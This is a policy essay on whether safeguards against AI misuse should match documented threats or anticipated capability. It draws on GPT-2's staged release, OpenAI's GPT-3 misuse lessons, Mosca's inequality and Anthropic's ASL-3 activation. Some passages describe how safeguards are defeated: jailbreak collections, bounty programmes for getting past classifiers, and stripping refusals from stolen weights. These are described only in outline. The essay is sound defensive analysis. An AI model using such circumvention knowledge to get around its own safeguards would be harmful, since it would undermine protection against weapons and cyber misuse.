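# Should safeguards against AI misuse match today's threats or expected capability gains?

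## What it means to size a safeguard

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software, summarise scientific papers and answer hard questions in chemistry and biology. These abilities are useful to almost everyone, including the few people who want to break into a hospital's network or make a toxin. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder or less damaging.

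Most discussion of misuse concerns either sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which describes the practices of the Forum's member AI companies.

Sizing a safeguard means choosing how strong, how broad and how early it should be. Developers and governments could base those choices on the misuse that investigators have documented so far, or on what next year's models will probably make possible. The second approach means paying now for protection against something that hasn't happened.

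### The kinds of safeguard

Developers can start protecting a model before they train it by filtering dangerous documents, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, out of the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, reports that this can be ten times more effective than later defences at preventing people from retraining a model for harmful ends. Filtering may also deprive the model of useful knowledge, since vaccine research draws on much of the same biology.

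Refusal training comes later in a model's development. Developers train the model on examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals until it declines such requests by itself. The weakness of this method, as a Frontier Model Forum brief on biological misuse points out, is that it changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying ability.

Classifiers are programs that read a model's incoming requests and outgoing answers and block whatever looks dangerous. Monitoring tracks an account over time to find patterns that no single message would reveal, such as repeated probing on one pathogen. Access control determines who may use a model or its riskier functions. A developer may check customers' identities, or release a model to a few vetted researchers and let more people in later. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose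 AI lists this kind of staged access among its examples.

These safeguards don't help much if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A person with a copy can strip out the refusals and run the model with no classifier or account check, so developers also have to protect the weights from theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

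Other safeguards have nothing to do with the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Screening matters because a design can't harm anyone until someone turns it into biological material. When the Frontier Model Forum wrote its brief, no law required screening and some sellers did not screen. The equivalents against cyberattacks are familiar measures such as stronger log-in checks, prompt repair of known flaws, and backups that an intruder can't reach.

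Writers disagree about what counts as a safeguard. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "misuse safeguards" for technical measures developers take to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, also includes tests before release, because their results shape the release conditions and the design of the other safeguards. For sizing, the most useful definition is the widest one, which also counts protections outside the model. If a DNA seller will turn down a dangerous order, a model that sometimes fails to refuse does less damage, so someone who looks only at the model will misjudge how much protection it needs.

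### Strength, breadth and timing

The strength of a safeguard is the effort an attacker must spend to get past it, in hours, skill or money. Some attackers will make that effort. Bengio and colleagues describe an initiative that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks that got leading models to break their developers' rules. So the practical question about a classifier is whether beating it takes an amateur ten minutes or an expert several weeks. Developers can estimate this with red teams, people who attack a system to find its weak points. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, starts with such an estimate and feeds it into a fuller model of risk.

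Breadth is the number of harmless requests the safeguard blocks along with the harmful ones. This number can be large even when the safeguard is accurate, because almost everyone who asks about viruses or network security has a legitimate reason. If one request in a million comes from a would-be attacker, and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it will block about a thousand harmless requests for every request from an attacker.

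Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call the general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They describe misuse as a chain in which a person gains a dangerous ability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Measures near the start of the chain tend to be the bluntest. In their example, a rule that a chatbot may never produce text about violence would also stop it from analysing novels that contain violence. They prefer to act later in the chain where that works. They think restricting the ability itself makes most sense when the possible harm is severe, when later measures do little on their own, or when a developer can target the restriction narrowly.

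Timing means whether the safeguard goes in before or after someone has shown the danger to be real. Whether a developer can wait for that evidence depends on the safeguard. A developer can add a classifier to a model that is already on the market, but has to filter the training data before training, and so before anyone can test what the finished model can do. Securing the weights can take longer still. Bengio and colleagues judge that some improvements could come fairly quickly, while securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A developer who has already published the weights can no longer keep them secret.

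The size of the harm also affects how early to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on risks from very capable AI, treats severe risks as a special case because waiting for them to happen before deciding what to do would be unacceptable. This reasoning supports acting early against a possible pandemic much more strongly than against a new style of phishing email.

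### Expected harm, today and later

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For misuse it helps to split up the probability, because people have to try before they can succeed:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented case, 200 people a year use an AI model to try to break into small companies' computers. One in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5 million. Expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. A new classifier would stop nine in ten of the successful attacks, preventing $9 million of harm a year. But it would cost $12 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work it would block, so on these numbers it isn't worth having.

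Suppose that next year's model attracts 300 attempts and raises the chance of success to 4%. Expected harm is then 300 × 0.04 × $5 million, or $60 million, and the same classifier prevents $54 million of it at the same cost of $12 million. Observed-threat sizing uses today's values in the formula, while anticipatory sizing uses the values for a later date, such as when the developer could have the safeguard ready.

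The later values are guesses, but even an unconfident guess can justify the classifier. Suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that next year's model turns out so dangerous, and that otherwise nothing changes. The classifier then prevents $13.5 million of harm on average, which is still more than it costs. At one chance in twenty, the figure drops to about $11 million and the developer should leave the classifier out. The decision can therefore depend on telling a one-in-ten danger from a one-in-twenty danger, and it is far from obvious that anyone can do that.

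Different safeguards also reduce different parts of the formula. Identity checks mostly reduce the number of attempts, since fewer people will try something criminal under their own name. Refusals and classifiers reduce the chance of success. Backups and vaccine stockpiles reduce the harm from each successful attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### Uplift, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

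The example attributes the whole $10 million to the AI model, which overstates the model's effect because some of the 200 attackers would succeed without it.

Uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without it. Suppose attackers with a search engine and no AI would succeed 0.2% of the time, and the model raises that to 1%. The uplift is then 0.8 percentage points, and the model accounts for $8 million of the harm.

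Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline. If the baseline is a world without AI, the marginal risk is the same $8 million. The baseline can also be the current world, where competitors' models are already on sale. If those models already bring attackers to 0.9%, the new model adds a tenth of a percentage point, or $1 million. For the same model and the same attackers, the choice of baseline changes the result by a factor of eight.

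Both figures are valid. A single developer assessing what its own release will change has reason to use the $1 million, since competitors' models will be available regardless. A government writing rules for the whole industry can't, because those models are part of what it is deciding about. Using the smaller figure can also understate the total effect of many releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. In the example, eight releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would take attackers from 0.2% to 1%, a fivefold rise.

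Uplift is hard to measure. The usual method, an uplift study, compares how well people do a task with an AI system and with, for instance, only the internet. Researchers can't lawfully have volunteers make a weapon, so they often use harmless stand-ins, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found the results mixed. One recent study found that AI without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but their samples were small, their participants may not have been typical, and the models they tested soon went out of date.

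Test scores don't fill the gap. According to a study in the same review, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but uplift depends on how far a novice could get with that knowledge in a real laboratory.

### The evidence dilemma

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to determine and keep changing. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects comes in slowly and major laws take years. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

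The dilemma is worse for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and AI companies have published analyses of what they do, so waiting at least produces information. There is much less to learn from with biological weapons. The law restricts the most direct experiments and governments classify much of the relevant data, so researchers have to rely on laboratory studies and modelling. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

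David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers on technology now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't foresee what it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The 2026 version has an extra difficulty because safeguards can become entrenched too. A bad rule adopted early may be about as hard to remove as a bad technology.

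The dilemma gives no reason, by itself, to prefer one mistake to the other. That takes a view about how bad the harms could be, how well anyone can see them coming and how long protection takes to build. There are four main positions:

- Developers should match safeguards to the misuse that people have actually documented, and strengthen them as the record grows, because protection against imagined attacks has real costs for honest users.
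- Developers should build for what coming models are likely to make possible, because good safeguards take time and some harms are too large to learn from afterwards.
- Developers should promise specified safeguards for any model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, and should set that level some way below the point where serious harm becomes possible.
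- Governments and companies should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to strengthen society's own defences, because no developer can keep such a capability contained for ever.

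## The case for matching safeguards to the threat seen today

People who want safeguards to follow documented misuse usually argue that AI has improved gradually, so what people do with this year's model is a fair guide to what they will do with next year's. They conclude that a developer can release a model, watch how people abuse it, and strengthen its safeguards before anything much worse arrives.

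Supporters of this approach also distrust prediction, because a developer can try to measure today's misuse but has to guess next year's. Researchers who try to imagine misuse tend to picture attackers as skilled as themselves, while most real attackers are much less skilled, so only real use shows what people attempt. A restriction also burdens honest users from the day it takes effect, even though the attack it is meant to stop may never come.

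The argument depends most on AI capabilities improving steadily. If next year's model can do something quite new, a careful study of this year's misuse won't reveal it.

### The GPT-2 release

The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained its 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. Getting a good passage took a few tries, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

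OpenAI withheld the trained model, the training code and the data, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version with about 124 million parameters. It said it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing emails. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that other laboratories could build the same thing, but thought that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they ought to publish.

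Many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as a bid for publicity. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they also complained that it made OpenAI's results harder to check, though people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased. In VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive because she thought it would hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the model. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, and that the press had then run headlines about a robot apocalypse.

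Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Photoshop had been around for thirty years without wrecking society, he said, because everyone knows that people can alter photographs, and he expected readers to grow similarly sceptical of machine-written text. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

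Zhang accepted that society has to restrict access to sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, because knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it. His case for releasing GPT-2 therefore doesn't support releasing a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

OpenAI changed course in May 2019 and began what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It also let outside researchers study versions that the public didn't have. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped select the samples. By then, more than five other groups had replicated the model.

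Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the largest version already public scored 6.72. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead, which is marginal-risk reasoning with its own previous release as the baseline. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

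Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision after five years in *Import AI 375*. Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI hadn't listed what was probably the most disruptive use, which was churning out low-grade articles to make money. Clark thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do. Few attackers have that much skill, and misuse spread widely only once anyone could use the technology through a simple web page.

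He also doubted that the delay had contained anything, and suspected that it had spurred other groups to build copies, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. A developer can't keep a technology scarce for long when its price falls quickly, and he roughly estimated that a model that cost about $100,000 to train in 2019 cost about $500 by 2024.

GPT-2 is good evidence against confident prediction, since OpenAI named the right misuses but got their timing and severity wrong. It is weaker evidence that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the model, and waiting nine months for a text generator was a fairly small sacrifice to find out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the decision in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that OpenAI tested the theory that nothing bad would happen while it could still stop. OpenAI could not recall the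 versions it had already published, but it could have declined to publish the next one.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI's experience with its next model, GPT-3, is better evidence for learning from use, because this time the company had real misuse to study. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. The misuse it found was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

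One safeguard from this period shows how a reasonable forecast can misdirect effort. In earlier propaganda campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce. After a pilot study with longer texts, it concluded that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater danger. In the meantime, the cap restricted every customer who wanted a long text for an honest purpose.

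This supports the premise that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn from theory, but OpenAI learned under favourable conditions. It started with a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to build, limited how much they could generate and could cut off anyone it caught misusing the model. OpenAI noted that its lessons apply best to models offered through an API. A developer that publishes a model's weights sees little of what people do with them and can't stop any of it. OpenAI also had time to learn, because medical spam does limited damage while a company works out how to block it.

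### The 2025 post and the objections to it

In March 2025 OpenAI turned this experience into a general principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways in which AI might reach human-level ability. If it happens in one sudden leap, developers can only rehearse for that moment, so they treat today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is how OpenAI described its GPT-2 decision. If progress is continuous, as the company now believes, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the developer releases a model, studies how people use and abuse it, and improves its protections.

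Elsewhere in the post, however, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it tries to develop protections early even for risks that aren't yet causing harm. It expects that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users, or keep a model to itself and release only technologies developed with it. OpenAI's stated policy is therefore mixed, and people who cite the GPT-2 passage as a general argument for waiting omit the parts that favor acting early.

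Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, still thought the passage did harm. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported his objections. Brundage argued that GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment, since OpenAI released it in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that nobody had based the decision on a coming leap in AI. His larger complaint was that the passage put the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, treating those concerns as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and letting the company keep releasing models in the meantime.

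Brundage is mostly right about the history. OpenAI's posts from 2019 discuss fake news, copying by other laboratories and the need for time to think, and don't appeal to a sudden arrival of human-level AI. But he makes the release sound better planned than it was. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it introduced the stages later.

Brundage's point about the burden of proof identifies a gap in the argument. Even if progress is gradual and forecasts are poor, it doesn't follow that a developer should release a model whenever evidence of danger is thin, because a poor forecast can be too low as well as too high. Releasing a model and watching for misuse is a sensible default for spam but not for anything that might start an epidemic, so his objection succeeds in the second case. He doesn't reject learning from use, and was the first author of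 OpenAI's 2022 lessons.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, raised a related worry with Nolan, that gradual releases may expose the public to dangerous abilities before anyone has dealt with them. This is an argument against learning from real use, and its strength depends on how much harm that learning involves. OpenAI could learn about medical spam by letting some of it happen, but nobody would want to learn about biological weapons that way.

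Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, challenged the premise of steady progress. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. If a new system differs greatly from its predecessor, experience with the earlier one helps much less.

Evidence for Trager's view came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports the company's own figures from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Someone who knew only how criminals had misused the older model would have had little reason to expect such an increase.

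In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Mythos was such a leap. He calls it only incrementally better than other recent models and notes that open-weight models can already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions. He and Trager could both be right, because a model's general ability may rise smoothly while one dangerous skill goes from almost never working to working often, and the particular skill is what matters to an attacker. Trager's objection is therefore strong against relying on records of misuse alone. It is weaker against a developer who also counts test results as evidence, since Anthropic found the jump in its own tests before any general release.

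Smooth growth can also be too fast for safeguards to keep up with. Suppose the harm from some kind of misuse doubles every six months and a new safeguard takes a year to build. A developer who sizes the safeguard to the harm visible at the start will finish it when the harm is four times as large. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about OpenAI's reasoning, arguing that people who respond only to the visible effects of exponential growth will respond too late. The observed-threat view therefore holds only if progress is both continuous and slow compared with the time it takes to build a defence.

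### Defence outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a good use from a bad one.

A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To avoid ever writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think biology is similar, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. Propagandists can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context themselves, so they don't need it to write falsehoods.

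Supporters of matching safeguards to current threats conclude that most defences belong downstream, at the points where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Traditional safety engineers think in much the same way. As McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they assess a self-driving car together with its roads, speed limits and weather.

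If this is right, a developer who makes a model's refusals stricter to prepare for future attacks will mostly block legitimate work. Effort does more good downstream, where defenders can see actual attacks and adapt to them.

The argument is persuasive for phishing and weaker for the gravest harms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusing all requests for nude images can be a worthwhile trade, even though the model can't know which of the people depicted have consented. By the same reasoning, a developer could refuse a narrow set of questions about dangerous pathogens, and the benefit could outweigh the harm to a few honest researchers. The context also doesn't have to come from a single message, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is far easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request alone. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply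 to their essay, sensibly argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it.

Their confidence about biology also looks less justified now. In 2024 they stressed that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the physical work. But the recent uplift study in Bengio and colleagues' review found that AI gave substantial help.

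Where to put a defence is a separate question from when to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to find out what attackers will be able to do with the newest models, so that defenders get early warning. The resulting defences would be outside the model, but this is still a form of anticipation.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the same two writers compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. Society would then have time to notice problems and respond. This supports the case for waiting even if models' capabilities jump suddenly, as long as their use spreads slowly. But attackers may adopt AI faster than organisations do, since a criminal can start using new software immediately, while a hospital has to test, buy and approve it first.

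### How much evidence a policy needs

Governments face their own version of the question in a dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argues that scientific understanding should inform AI rules and that those rules should speed up the production of evidence.

Clark had drawn a similar lesson from GPT-2. OpenAI had backed its warning about fake news with a study but run no experiment on impersonation, which he thought made its fears harder for others to trust. He also worried that governments rarely give up powers, so a rule written for an imagined danger may stay in force after the fear has passed. He preferred measures that would make sense in any future, such as having governments track what AI systems can do.

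Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* before the *Science* article, in reply to the broader call for such policy. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a government that demands too much evidence will systematically neglect some risks. They also point to people who used the same language to delay regulation and protect the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985.

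The parallel with tobacco is imperfect because the tobacco companies were resisting evidence that already existed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Much of the evidence about AI and biological weapons doesn't exist yet. The tobacco case is a good reason to be suspicious when an AI developer demands proof, since companies can abuse such demands, but it doesn't show that governments should impose strict safeguards before the proof exists.

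Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they argue against assuming that evidence will appear without any effort to gather it. Developers hold most of the records of how people use their models, and in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how well monitoring worked. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 goals for doing so, and find that the seven jurisdictions they examined, including China, the European Union and the United States, could all do substantially more.

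This refutes the strict version of the observed-threat view, in which a government does nothing until someone has been hurt. It has little force against the position of Bommasani and his co-authors, who also want rules that generate evidence. Requiring developers to report the misuse they find would restrict honest users very little, so a government could adopt that rule well before anyone can show that stricter safeguards are worth the burden they impose.

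## The case for building safeguards ahead of expected capability

People who favour building safeguards for expected capability make three arguments. The first is that a developer who waits for misuse may not always be able to strengthen its safeguards quickly. The second is that nobody can take back a model once its weights are public, and the third is that new safeguards have faults that are discovered only in use. These arguments don't all justify the same kind of early action.

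### Lead time

A safeguard's lead time is how long a developer needs to design, build, test and deploy it. Some safeguards have short lead times. Anthropic estimates in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it can reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered attack within days or weeks. A developer can reasonably wait to make such repairs until someone finds the attack.

Protecting the weights takes longer. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls for this, such as requiring two people to approve access. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. To set those limits, the company had to work out how data was flowing out of its systems. No company could do all this within a week of discovering that its new model was dangerous.

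A developer that starts building safeguards too late must either delay the finished model or release it without adequate safeguards. Delaying is safe but costs sales every week, so the company will be tempted to decide that its safeguards are adequate after all.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can fix a fault in a hosted model's safeguards, but a fault in a published model lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. The same is true of stolen weights. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that whoever holds them can disable the safeguards.

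Before publishing a model, a developer has to forecast what others could make of it, as well as test whether it is harmless now. People go on improving a model after its release, by retraining it or giving it better tools, so one that fails at a dangerous task today may manage it next year.

### Finding faults while they are cheap

A new classifier may block too many honest chemists or miss an attack its builders didn't think of. If the model it guards can't help much with building a weapon, these failures do little damage, and the developer can fix them before a more dangerous model arrives.

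Anthropic tested its classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that didn't need them, and offered outsiders rewards for getting past them. This programme and other red-teaming turned up a few attacks that might have worked. The company found ways to block these attacks and greatly reduced the number of harmless requests that the classifiers stopped.

OpenAI had learned from GPT-3's customers how people misuse a model. Anthropic paid people to attack its safeguards so that it could learn how they fail without waiting for real attackers. A developer can therefore learn much of this without burdening the public, which weakens the case for switching a safeguard on for everyone before anyone needs it. But testers can't show, for instance, how many honest requests a classifier will block, because that depends on what millions of ordinary customers ask.

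### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations should replace vulnerable encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer large enough to break it, and sooner still if they have long-term secrets to protect. Much secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, which rests on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one, but a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists.

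His rule, which *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) restates, uses three lengths of time. X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years the move to new encryption will take, and Z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break the old kind. An organisation needs to act if:

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and a capable quantum computer is 15 years away. If it starts replacing the encryption now, the records it sends under the old encryption in year 5 must stay secret until year 25, but anyone who copied them can read them from year 15. To prevent this, the hospital needed to start the replacement ten years ago.

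The rule also fits AI misuse if its terms change. The adaptation is the author's own, not Mosca's:

- X is how many months attackers can go on using an unprotected model after its release.
- Y is how many months the developer needs to build a safeguard and fix its worst faults.
- Z is how many months remain until attackers could get serious help from the developer's models.

The developer of a hosted model can add a safeguard or withdraw the model at any time, so it mainly needs to compare how long a safeguard takes to build with how soon a dangerous model will arrive. Suppose a classifier takes nine months to build and three more to debug, and the developer expects to have a dangerously capable model in ten months. Even if it starts now, it will have to hold the model back for two months or release it with a faulty classifier. If the model were 18 months away, the developer could wait six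 months before starting.

Now suppose another developer publishes its weights. Its safeguard is to filter the training data, and it needs eight months to produce a filtered model. Attackers keep using a downloaded model for about 24 months, and in 20 months better retraining methods will have made such models dangerous. X + Y is 32 and Z is 20, so this developer is a year late. Any unfiltered model it published in the last four months will still be in use when those 20 months are up. Filtering takes less time than building the classifier, but the developer needed to start much earlier.

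Unlike a bank, which can't postpone the arrival of quantum computers, a developer can postpone its own next model, so finishing safeguards late may cost it money without causing a disaster. But it can't postpone other developers' models, so protections outside the model, such as DNA screening, have to be ready for whichever developer reaches a given capability first or takes the least care.

Nobody knows Z, either. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on measuring cryptographic security, shows that when the arrival date is uncertain, the best policy is to migrate once the probability of arrival passes a threshold that depends on the cost of migrating and how long the data must stay secret. Any published deadline therefore implies a forecast. The paper treats a 2035 date for retiring vulnerable encryption as defensible for short-lived data but too late for long-lived secrets.

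A decision to wait also relies on a forecast. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a developer who puts it off is betting, perhaps reasonably, that nobody will need it within the year.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In December 2026, the US government applied this kind of reasoning to AI itself. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies had issued a joint warning after AI companies told them of discoveries that affected the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

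Little public evidence supports the warning, since the agencies named neither the companies nor the affected systems. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers noted that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Anthropic agreed that the method had no practical consequences for today's security, but wrote that the finding lowered the company's long-term confidence in this type of mathematics.

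Anthropic's discovery is a poor reason to hurry because it concerns the new encryption that the NSA wants people to adopt, not the old encryption it wants them to drop. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies had the discovery in mind, and the NSA left the new standards unchanged. The discovery better supports another NSA request, "cryptographic agility", which is the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly when someone finds a flaw. Agility shortens the time needed to migrate, which is Y in Mosca's terms.

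The stronger reasons for haste concern timing. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, a strategy that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Manufacturers also build some protections into equipment for its whole working life, so an agency that buys the wrong machine now may have to replace it. The agencies want to strengthen systems before AI with these abilities is widely used, including by criminals, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

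Officials were therefore acting on an expected capability, but this was an easy case. Companies and agencies were already replacing their encryption because of quantum computers. In March, Google had brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029, and in June a presidential order had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems. AI gave them another reason to hurry with work they had to do anyway. A developer that blocks honest biologists' questions to prepare for a future model has no such second reason, and may burden them for nothing.

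### Why Anthropic acted early on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this harder kind of decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models had been at ASL-2, for which the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

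Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below this threshold to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved somewhat on stand-ins for tasks involved in making a biological weapon, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and it wanted to begin work on them because it expected to have to revise them.

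Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Its behaviour was more worrying in sessions with expert red-teamers, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out. The company admitted that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on. It activated ASL-3 while the testing continued, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

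Anthropic's policy requires it to apply the higher standard to any model that it hasn't shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so it had less choice than it suggested by calling the decision proactive. Anthropic did prepare proactively, though. If it had started work on the classifiers only when the results for Opus 4 came in, it would probably have had to delay the release or break its own rule.

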